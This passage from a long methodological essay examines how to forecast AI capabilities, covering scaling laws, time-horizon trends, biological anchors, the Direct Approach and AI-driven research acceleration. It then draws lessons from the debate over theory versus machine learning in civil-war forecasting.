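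Scaling laws forecast loss well, average performance less well, and a single dangerous skill poorly. A low loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, which found that training computation predicts the combined score on a large collection of tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. General ability is also hard to forecast precisely from computation. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of computation within a family of models trained by the same recipe, but the slope ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across three families. With their average slope, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, but the plausible range ran from no reduction to fiftyfold.

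Researchers once disagreed about whether some skills could be forecast at all. In 2022, Srivastava and colleagues, and then Wei and colleagues, described "emergent abilities", on which small models scored almost nothing and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and counts as correct only if all ten are right. As success on each step rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 95%, success on the whole task rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%.

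Scoring individual steps gives earlier warning than scoring only complete success. The jump in the all-or-nothing score still matters, because an attack that needs ten steps fails if any one of them goes wrong, so the chance of real harm may rise just as abruptly. A forecaster can extrapolate the success rate on each step separately and multiply the results to estimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, provided that failures on different steps are roughly independent.

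### How extrapolations go wrong

Saturation is the most immediate problem. Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the data for Opus 4.6, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated only weeks after its release. With so few hard tasks left, small decisions by the analyst can greatly change the estimated time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the fitting procedure that cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. It affected older models less, so it also lowered the estimated growth rate.

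Scores near zero cause the opposite problem. A model that fails all 100 questions on a test might have a true success rate of 0.1%, but a model with a rate of 3% would also fail them all about one time in twenty. In log-odds, these rates are −6.9 and −3.5. If progress is one log-odds unit a year, as in the invented example at the start of this section, two models with identical scores could be more than three years apart.

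Equal steps on the chosen scale may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while models were improving over the easier range would overestimate later progress.

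Most of the error ranges above allow for noise in the data but not for a badly chosen curve. Pimpale and colleagues produced theirs by resampling the models 10,000 times and refitting the same equations. Resampling more times would not add to the few frontier models in the data or test a different curve.

The trend may also hold for tidy tests but not for ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert scores on Epoch AI's version of the common scale into time horizons, which adds error, and critics object that some of the real tasks may have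 been impossible. Still, conversion error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap probably matters less for hacking, where an attack either works or doesn't, than for a weapons project, where many steps can't be checked quickly.

The period over which a trend is measured can change a forecast by more than a year. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put METR's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At these rates, the 5.6 doublings from a working week to a working year would take 39, 34 and 25 months. A longer period provides more data, but some of it may describe conditions that no longer hold. Progress may since have sped up again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as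 fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Faster progress in one field may not carry over to another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on those subjects, which also suit training by trial and error because computers can check the answers automatically. Someone forecasting a biology threshold needs evidence beyond the trend line to judge whether the same conditions hold in biology.

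## Forecasting from theory

For some dangerous abilities, forecasters have no trend in scores to extrapolate, because nobody has built a test or because every model still fails it. They can instead state conditions that would be sufficient for the ability, estimate when developers will meet them, and put probability distributions over the unknowns.

Anthropic's AI research threshold is one example. Suppose that replacing the research staff requires AI that can write all the code, AI that can choose experiments as well as the staff do, and enough computing power to run those experiments. Suppose also that the chances of having each by the end of 2028 are 90%, 50% and 60%, which are invented numbers. If the three are independent, the chance of having all of them is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%. They probably aren't independent, since a surge in investment would help with all three. The joint chance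 could then be as high as 50%, the chance of the least likely requirement. If developers find a way to do without one of the three, even 50% could be too low.

### When theory has the advantage

Erdil argues that theory suits tasks AI cannot yet do, and cites forecasts that failed because they were based on what AI could do at the time. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer would have to write explicit rules for every situation. Deep learning removed that need within a few years. Other economists then described AI as a machine for making predictions cheaply, which fitted the systems of the mid-2010s but not later ones that write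 and program. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics and answering questions.

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks exposed to language models (20%) by the share of those tasks worth automating (23%) and by a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better language models, but objects that ten years will bring systems that can do tasks outside the original 20%.

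These examples are good evidence against treating AI's present skills as a limit on its future ones. They are weaker evidence against extrapolating measured trends, because only Hanson's forecast extended a rate of progress, and that rate came from experts' impressions. Erdil also chose the failed forecasts with hindsight. The argument is strongest for a task on which every model scores near zero, because forecasters can learn almost nothing from such scores about when models will succeed.

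### Erdil's calculation

The human brain shows that a task is possible and gives a rough ceiling on what it should cost. For any mental task people can do, Erdil argues that the following should be enough to build a neural network that does it:

- about 10^15 operations per second to run it;
- about 10^24 operations to train it, roughly what a brain performs in its first 30 years;
- as much training data as a person takes in over that time;
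- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which should take far fewer than 10^45 operations to find, since physics limits how much useful computation evolution can have done.

Developers can already meet all of these for most tasks except the last. The unknown is therefore how much computation the search for a good enough algorithm will take. Erdil makes it log-uniform, which means that every factor of ten between the computation spent so far and 10^45 is equally likely to contain the answer. If developers have spent 10^30 operations, fifteen factors of ten remain. Erdil expected total spending to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which covers three of them:

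chance of success = log₁₀(growth) / log₁₀(upper bound / lower bound) = 3/15 = 20%

Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then adds that the real chance should be significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

The answer depends on how much compute has been used so far, which Erdil puts anywhere from 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and on the upper bound and shape of the distribution, which are also open to dispute.

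| Assumption | Chance after a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform from 10^30 to 10^45 | 20% |
| Lower bound of 10^26 | 16% |
| Upper bound of 10^41 | 27% |
| Each factor of ten less likely than the last, falling steadily to zero at 10^45 | 36% |
| Each factor of ten more likely than the last, rising steadily from zero at 10^30 | 4% |

The lower bound hardly matters, even though it is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand. The shape of the distribution matters far more. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over the number of operations, instead of its logarithm, would get a probability of about one in a trillion, because nine-tenths of all the numbers below 10^45 lie above 10^44. The log-uniform shape is a reasonable assumption when the order of magnitude is unknown, but it is still an assumption. It also implies that after each failure, the next increase of the same proportion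 is more likely to succeed. If developers reach 10^33 operations without success, the next thousandfold increase covers three of the remaining twelve factors of ten, which gives it a 25% chance of success.

The calculation concerns algorithms that match the brain in general, so the date it gives can be far too late for a single dangerous ability. Eighteen months after Erdil published these odds, OpenAI declared that Astra had met its Critical level in hacking. With the same reasoning, it is easier to predict the order in which narrower abilities will arrive than the dates. AI should do well first at tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution has given people no especially efficient method. Evolution refined sight and movement for far longer than scientific reasoning, so in biology, AI would learn to plan an experiment long before it could carry one out by hand.

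### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report forecast the year when a developer could afford to train a model that, run in many copies, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution. It became the best-known theoretical forecast of AI, although Cotra described its estimates as "very much in flux". Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms. The table gives the figures from Epoch AI's summary of the report.

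| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network that does as much computation as the brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
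| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback that takes up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight went to the possibility that all six were too low. The horizon here is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse, and Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty.

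Cotra then projected when a developer could afford the necessary training run. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's economy. Under these assumptions, the chance that a developer could afford the run was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

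That date now looks late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra predicted the construction of giant data centres fairly well but greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, which was about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. Effective computation, the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year.

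The table uses a simplified version of Cotra's forecast to show how much the growth rate matters. It assumes constant growth and ignores Cotra's spending limit and the faster growth Cotra expected before 2025. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so the medium-horizon anchor was 11.5 factors of ten higher.

| Growth in effective computation | Yearly factor | Date |
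|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.5 | 2049 |
| The same, with algorithms improving threefold a year | 5.6 | 2035 |
| Measured growth | 10.7 | 2031 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone brings the forecast date forward by fourteen years. Making the requirement ten times smaller brings it forward by only one year at the measured growth rate, or about two and a half at Cotra's. The growth rate matters more because an error in it compounds every year, while an error in the requirement applies only once.

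Cotra said algorithmic progress was the least researched component. Her estimate of it came mainly from one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark but not on a goal nobody had reached. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as AlexNet's, where researchers had already made most of the simple gains.

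The anchors are harder to judge. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10^26 operations. With algorithms improving threefold each year since 2020, that was equivalent to about 2 × 10^28 operations with 2020 algorithms, slightly more than the lifetime anchor. If effective computation has kept growing at the same pace, the medium-horizon anchor was still about 10,000 times higher than the level reached by late 2026. Astra had crossed OpenAI's hacking threshold by then, so even a perfect forecast of when transformative AI would arrive would have given too late a date for that capability.

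### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use a test of imitation instead of a comparison with the brain. They assume that an AI is as competent as a scientist if a trained judge cannot tell the AI's scientific papers from the scientist's. One can then use a scaling law to estimate how much training an AI would need to pass this test.

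In the law from Hoffmann and colleagues, the excess loss above the minimum, E, measures how far the model's text departs from human text. An ideally rational judge collects evidence at roughly that rate with every token, which is a word or part of a word. Moving from even odds to 90% certainty takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence, so:

tokens needed ≈ slowdown × 2.2 / excess loss

The slowdown factor allows for real people being worse than an ideal judge at telling the model's text from human text. With an excess loss of 0.01, an ideal judge needs about 220 tokens. A person who is 53 times slower needs about 11,700, which is more than the 5,600 in a typical scientific paper, so the model would pass by this standard.

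Epoch AI turned the method into a dated forecast by comparing the requirement with projected spending, chip performance and algorithms. It lowered the estimated requirement because imitating people perfectly may be harder than doing useful science, and it took into account that training runs of about 10^25 operations had not produced transformative AI. Its median forecast for transformative AI was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Its starting estimate for algorithmic progress was about a 2.5-fold gain a year, much closer to what happened than Cotra's figure.

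The slowdown of 53 came from a poll of Epoch's own staff, who also put the length of text that an AI must sustain between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) varied both guesses in a version of the model with a median of 2033.

| Change | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Judges 5 to 100 times slower than ideal, instead of 7 to 433 | 2039 |
| Text ten times longer | 2057 |
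| Judges only 2 to 5 times slower than ideal | 2076 |

The scaling law explains these large shifts. To fool a judge for ten times as long, a model must cut its excess loss to a tenth, which takes about three million times as much computation with the exponents Epoch used. Better data on judges would therefore improve the forecast more than better data on chips. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown, but the forecast was made without its result.

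The 2029 median is still three years away, and it is close to some recent estimates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of the group's forecasters had moved their median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers to mid-2028. This agreement doesn't validate the Direct Approach, because equally defensible guesses about judges would have produced a date in the 2050s.

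Theory can give an earlier or a later date than data. Kurzweil's 1999 argument from the brain gave 2029, while Hanson's 2012 extrapolation gave the 2110s or beyond. The date from Cotra's 2020 theory, however, now looks late given the progress measured since. A forecaster who gives theory more weight out of caution, or less weight to prepare for an early arrival, may therefore get the opposite of what they intended.

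### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Spending on training can't grow faster than the world economy forever. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, and that the most anyone would ever spend on one was between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. If spending doubled every year, it would reach the lower limit in 2031 and the upper one around 2038. The best counterargument is that AI can pay for its own growth. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the leading companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group doesn't take this projection literally, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. But the limit on spending depends on what AI earns, so predicting when spending will slow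 requires a forecast of AI's usefulness, which is close to what the forecaster was trying to find out.

Chips and electricity could run short sooner, since factories and power plants take years to build. Better algorithms would still make each chip more productive. If computation stopped growing while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective computation would grow at a little under half its recent pace on a logarithmic scale. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips, so a shortage could slow algorithmic progress too.

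Data may be the tighter limit. AI Futures Project suspects that a data shortage would delay progress somewhat if AI-written text proved a poor substitute for human text. But people become experts after reading far less text than a language model does, so a shortage limits current algorithms rather than AI in general. This argument is stronger for programming than for biology, where someone has to run laboratory experiments to get results.

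One argument for an early slowdown has been partly tested. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at the current rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing capacity. METR's November 2026 estimate shows no slowdown yet, with capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. Either other improvements made up for the limit or it has yet to take effect.

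### AI that does AI research

The main theoretical argument for acceleration is that AI can speed up its own development. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement makes research faster, but it also uses up the easier ideas. If a doubling of AI's ability makes research s times as fast and the next doubling takes h times as much research, then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × h/s

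Suppose, hypothetically, that the first doubling takes 12 months. If s = 2 and h = 1.5, the next doublings take nine months, then about seven, then five, and with no other limits, infinitely many would occur within four years. If s = 1.5 and h = 2, they take 16 months, then 21, then 28. AI speeds up research in both cases, so evidence that it already does so is not evidence of a runaway process. A forecaster needs to know whether s is larger than h, and nobody has measured either with much precision.

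The best objection is that research involves more than thinking and writing code. If waiting for experiments takes half of a project's time, even instant coding only doubles its speed. AI Futures Project accepts that experiments become the bottleneck once AI has automated coding, but expects AI to develop better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Developers could also move towards research that needs less computing power. In the group's simulations, outcomes range from superintelligence within months to a feedback loop that stalls until more chips arrive.

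So far, measured growth in computation and algorithms has moved forecasts at least as much as the feedback loop has. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the loop to Cotra's framework and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. A later recalculation with the measured growth rates moved it to 2030.

### Necessary, sufficient and unmeasured

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He forecast that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow at once. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, points out that supercomputers were this fast by 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had treated a condition that might be necessary as sufficient, an error that better charts of computing power would not have corrected.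 Yudkowsky argues that the date also depends on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, "and about this we know almost nothing".

Later forecasts based on comparisons with the brain have done better. AI Futures Project considers the method's record surprisingly good, because around 2000 both Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted AGI in the late 2020s. But these few forecasts were picked out after it became clear which ones were holding up, and in 1999 Moravec moved his own date to 2040.

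Forecasters can also mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one. Training a model with as much computation as evolution used might well produce general intelligence, but nobody has shown that it takes that much. Karnofsky defends Cotra's method on these grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. An upper bound can show that an ability is likely by a certain date, but the ability may arrive sooner, so the bound is no reason for a security team to wait.

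Cotra's forecast also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Forecasters can address this by giving every input a range, rerunning the forecast with each input at both ends of its range, and seeing which input moves the date most. In the simplified calculation above, changing the yearly gain from algorithms from 1.3-fold to threefold shifts the date by fourteen years. If the most influential input rests on a single study or an office poll, the published range of dates should include the results from both ends of that input's range.

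## Choosing a model's inputs by theory: the evidence from political instability

A forecaster who fits a statistical model to past cases has to decide which inputs to include. They can choose a few based on a theory of causes, or use an algorithm to select the useful ones from all available measurements. Researchers who forecast civil wars and the collapse of governments have tried both methods and have argued in print about which works better.

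### Four inputs for the whole world

In 2010, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, presented a model built for a task force that the CIA funds. It forecasts civil wars, genocides, collapses of central authority and sudden losses of democracy two years ahead, from four inputs:

- the type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy;
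- infant mortality, relative to the world average;
- whether at least four neighbouring countries have armed conflicts;
- whether the state discriminates severely against a minority.

Instability began in only 1.9% of about 7,500 country-years, so the researchers borrowed a method that doctors use to study rare diseases. They matched each of 117 onsets with three randomly chosen countries from the same region that were stable at the time. For example, if an African country became unstable in 1969, they compared its 1967 data with that of three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971. This matching prevents a model from scoring well just by learning that some regions and decades were more violent than others.

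The model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases. Regime type mattered most. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were 37 times as high in a partial democracy split between uncompromising factions as in a full autocracy.

The same accuracy produces more false alarms per correct warning outside the matched sample, where onsets are much rarer than one case in four. Goldstone and colleagues also ranked every eligible country by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the weights. The highest-risk fifth included 18 of the 21 countries that became unstable, along with 233 cases in which no instability began. Only 7% of the warnings were correct, compared with about 60% in the matched sample, although the model distinguished countries that became unstable from those that didn't equally well in both. A 7% risk is still four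 times the average for those years.

The test was also less independent than it looks. The researchers hid the later data when they set the weights, but they had already used data up to 2003 to choose the four inputs. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists this as a common form of leakage, in which information from the test cases reaches the model and makes it look better than it is. Only four of the 21 onsets were not in the data used to choose the inputs. The model put three of those four in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are a very small sample. The model's accuracy also fell in later years.

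The researchers took candidate inputs from theory and chose which to keep by predictive accuracy. They tried inequality, inflation, ethnic diversity, oil exports and many other factors from the literature, but most did not improve predictions once the model included the four inputs. They also tried the inputs from an influential 2003 theory by James Fearon and David Laitin, which emphasises conditions that favour rebels over weak states. A model with those inputs classified about 71% of cases correctly, compared with 82% for the four inputs on the same data. Neural networks did not do substantially better than simple regression, although the researchers had expected to need a complex model.

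The political scientist James Vreeland objected to the regime categories because coders partly used low-level political violence to identify factionalism, so the model might have been using existing violence to predict later violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding direct measures of unrest to the model. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which suggests that the effect did not just reflect fighting already under way.

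### Significant inputs that barely predict

An input is statistically significant if its relation to the outcome would be unlikely to arise by chance. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, argue that researchers paid too much attention to significance. Studies of conflict had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance about where war would break out.

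A hypothetical example shows how a variable can be statistically significant but predict poorly. Suppose half of 8,000 country-years are in mountainous countries. Civil war begins in 2.5% of those and in 1.5% of the rest, giving 100 onsets against 60. If mountains made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about once in 700 tries, so the result is highly significant. But a model that ranks countries by whether they have mountains gets an AUC of only 0.56, barely better than guessing. With thousands of cases, even a weak relation can be statistically significant.

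Some inputs also differ between countries but don't change over time. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) gives the example of mountains in Bolivia and Paraguay, which might help explain why one country has more wars than the other but can't show which year a war will start. Reports of protests and clashes change from month to month, so they are more useful for predicting when a war will start.

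*Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) tested Fearon and Laitin's model on the years 2000 to 2009. With a probability cut-off of 50%, the model correctly predicted two of 33 onsets. That cut-off is high for such rare events, but a lower one produces more false alarms. In an example from Predictive Heuristics, a cut-off of 10% gave 15 correct predictions and 245 false alarms.

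### The dispute over escalation theory

*Forecasting Civil Wars* (Blair and Sambanis, 2020) is the most direct test of whether theory improves the choice of inputs. Blair and Sambanis used a database that sorts news events into more than 300 categories, from denying responsibility to ethnic cleansing. They selected the kinds of events that theories of escalation connect with the start of a war, whereas most forecasters had merged the categories into broad indices, such as hostile and cooperative acts. They compared the resulting small model with four alternatives built more mechanically, including one based on the database's full coding scheme.

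They reported an AUC of 0.82 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.85 for six months, better than the alternatives. Their model also beat models based on slowly changing features of countries, such as income and terrain. They concluded that over short periods, information about events could replace information about a country's structure.

Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, reanalysed the data and got the opposite ranking, with several of the mechanical models beating the theoretical one. The ranking changed mainly because they calculated AUC differently. AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of onsets a model catches against the share of peaceful cases it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for flagging a case is lowered. When there are few onsets, the curve has visible steps. Blair and Sambanis had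 fitted a smooth curve, while Beger and colleagues used the stepped curve, which is standard in the field. They also found that two of the structural models had been set up incorrectly, and that the scoring for early 2016 counted wars already in progress instead of new ones.

Blair and Sambanis replied in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* (2021) that the criticism was wrong or made no difference to their results. They called the choice of curve subjective and reported that their model did at least as well as the alternatives on a range of other measures.

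Kapoor and Narayanan found only 11 war onsets in the test data, too few to settle the argument. With so few, moving one onset from the top of a model's ranking to the middle lowers its AUC by about 0.045. They calculated a 95% range of 0.66 to 0.95 for the reported AUC of 0.85. Even with the smoothed curves that favoured the theoretical model, its lead over each of the four alternatives was small enough to be due to chance. The staircase curves are the safer choice because they don't assume a shape, but using them doesn't make up for the small number of onsets.

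Waiting for enough wars to narrow such a range would take a very long time. Its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of onsets, so a range a quarter as wide would need 16 times as many onsets, or 176. Goldstone and colleagues counted only 141 episodes of instability of every kind, worldwide, from 1955 to 2003. Comparing two models on the same wars takes somewhat fewer onsets, because some of the luck affects both models equally.

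The two sides disagree more about this result than about theory. Blair and Sambanis want forecasters to test whether theory is useful. Beger and colleagues accept that theory can matter, but they think pitting it against machine learning is unproductive and would rather use forecasts to test theories. *The shape of things to come?*, by Chiba and Gleditsch, provides some separate support for theory. A model using measures of grievance between groups forecast civil war better than a conventional model did, and adding event data improved the forecasts only modestly.

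### Giving the algorithm more to work with

Several studies seemed to show that complex machine learning was far better at predicting civil war than logistic regression, an older and simpler method. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on civil war that had published their code and data. The four that claimed a clear advantage for complex methods all had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together, so the filled-in values carried information between the two. Another used inputs that were close stand-ins for war itself. After correction, the complex methods were no better in three of the four papers, and in the other their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

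Large amounts of data can still be useful. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh used an algorithm to reduce 3.8 million newspaper articles to a set of topics, then used the topics to forecast conflict. This made it possible to forecast some outbreaks in previously peaceful countries, which are especially hard to predict. Because the algorithm didn't use data on where wars had occurred, it could shrink a huge number of inputs without picking those that matched past wars by chance.

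*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) reports the strongest recent result for letting an algorithm find its own patterns. Its neural network, HydraNet, forecasts violence up to 36 months ahead in squares about 55 kilometres wide. The only inputs are past deaths from three kinds of violence: fighting that involves a state, fighting between other groups, and attacks on civilians. Von der Maase trained HydraNet on data up to 2015, tested it on Africa from 2016 to 2018, and compared it with the 2020 version of VIEWS, an early-warning system that combines many models and also uses political, economic and geographic inputs.

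The main measure was average precision. Precision is the share of a model's warnings that are correct, and average precision summarises it over many cut-offs. Random guessing would score about 0.005 here.

| Violence | Measure | VIEWS | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a state | Average precision | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| | AUC | 0.921 | 0.907 |
| | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.005 | 0.009 |
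| Between other groups | Average precision | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| | AUC | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| | Brier score | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Against civilians | Average precision | 0.138 | 0.162 |
| | AUC | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| | Brier score | 0.003 | 0.007 |

HydraNet won on average precision, the measure von der Maase had tuned it to maximise, for all three kinds of violence. It lost on AUC for two of them and on the Brier score for all three. Average precision and AUC depend only on the order of the forecasts, while the Brier score also depends on their calibration. Giving every square the average chance of about 0.5% would produce a Brier score of about 0.005, better than HydraNet's 0.009 for violence involving a state. HydraNet is therefore good at picking out dangerous places, but anyone who needs probabilities would have to recalibrate its forecasts first.

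HydraNet and VIEWS also differ in both their inputs and the kind of model they use, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. VIEWS uses political and economic inputs as well as past violence, and these may have improved its forecasts while its older methods made them worse. A cleaner test would be to train HydraNet with and without the political and economic inputs.

Past violence also predicts whether a war will continue much better than it predicts whether a new one will start. Goldstone and colleagues studied countries that had been stable for years, so they had little recent violence to learn from. Blattman, Dube and colleagues had unusually rich local data from Indonesia and Colombia, but their models still predicted new outbreaks poorly. An AI model's first success at a dangerous task is more like a new outbreak than a continuing war.

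### Candidate inputs for AI forecasts

Forecasters of AI capabilities have at least five plausible inputs, and each has a drawback.

| Input | Reason to include it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Scaling laws connect it to a model's loss | Developers have mostly stopped publishing it |
| Reinforcement learning computation | It helped to produce reasoning models | It was small before late 2024, so few models show its effect |
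| Algorithmic efficiency | Better algorithms need less computation for the same ability | Researchers estimate it from performance, which is what they want to forecast |
| Spending | It pays for future computation | It adds little once computation is known |
| Release date | It is public and partly stands in for the other four | It assumes that the others keep growing as before |

Including all five would be risky with so little data. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had scores from only eight frontier models. With eight models, a regression with seven inputs and a constant can fit every score exactly, even if the inputs are random numbers. Testing inputs one at a time can also make useless inputs look predictive. If a forecaster tries 20 useless and unrelated inputs, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

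The inputs also tend to rise together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate from the data. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty about the effect of each is about three times as large as if they were unrelated. This may not harm the forecast while both keep growing at their usual rates, but it matters a great deal if one stops growing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year the time horizon doubles twice, training computation grows fivefold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Regressions on release date and on effective computation would fit this history equally well. If training computation then stops growing while algorithms keep improving, the date regression still predicts six doublings over three years, a 64-fold increase. The effective-computation regression predicts about 2.4 doublings, or roughly a fivefold increase. The forecaster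 can't tell from past scores which is right, and so needs a theory of what drives progress.

Theory can also reduce the number of effects to estimate from the data. For example, using effective computation as a single input replaces two effects with one by assuming that a tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as ten times the computation. Theory can also constrain the direction of an effect. More training computation should not make models less capable, other things being equal, so a negative estimate probably means that the regression has failed to separate the effects of two inputs. Theory can set limits as well, such as a maximum score of 100%.

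An input is useful for forecasting only if its value is known when the forecast is made or is easier to predict than the outcome. Goldstone and colleagues met this condition by using data from two years before each onset of instability. An AI forecaster could similarly use today's spending on chips and data centres to forecast the models that will later be trained on them. A regression that uses training computation from the same year as the outcome needs a separate forecast of that computation, and errors in that forecast carry over into the result.

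The mountains in the civil war example also have an equivalent in AI. Whether a developer publishes its model's weights could be a highly significant predictor of scores, because the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones. But if the gap stays constant, this input doesn't help predict when the frontier will reach a threshold.

### Theory's part in one regression

Pimpale and colleagues' preferred method for forecasting benchmark scores used a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date, and an S-curve to predict its score from that rating. The method is close to purely data-driven, but the data determined only four numbers, two in each equation, after people had made several other choices.

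| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Release date as the input | Mainly practical: training computation was often unpublished |
| Only frontier models in the first equation | Theory: the forecast is about the best models, not typical ones |
| A straight line from date to rating | Theory: whatever drives progress will keep advancing steadily |
| One general rating for every benchmark | Theory: different skills improve largely together |
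| An S-curve from rating to score | Theory: a score cannot go below 0% or above 100% |

A forecaster who doubts that one general rating works for biology could fit the second equation to older models and check whether it overestimates newer models' biology scores.

Adding reinforcement learning computation to the first equation would mean estimating a fifth number from the data. The input makes theoretical sense, but its estimated effect would depend almost entirely on models released since late 2024. The effect of any other improvement from the same period, such as better training data, could be mistaken for the effect of this input. To find out whether the input helps, the forecaster should choose it before looking at the test results, then run a backtest with and without it.

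The backtest must avoid the kinds of leakage that misled civil war researchers. The forecaster should split the models by date, because a random split would use data from later models to predict earlier ones. The ratings must also use only information available at the time of the forecast and exclude the benchmark being predicted. If the extra input doesn't clearly reduce the error for later models, the date-only version is the better default. The forecaster can still use the larger version to work out what would happen if growth in computing power slowed.

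## Starting from theory and updating on data: the evidence from elections

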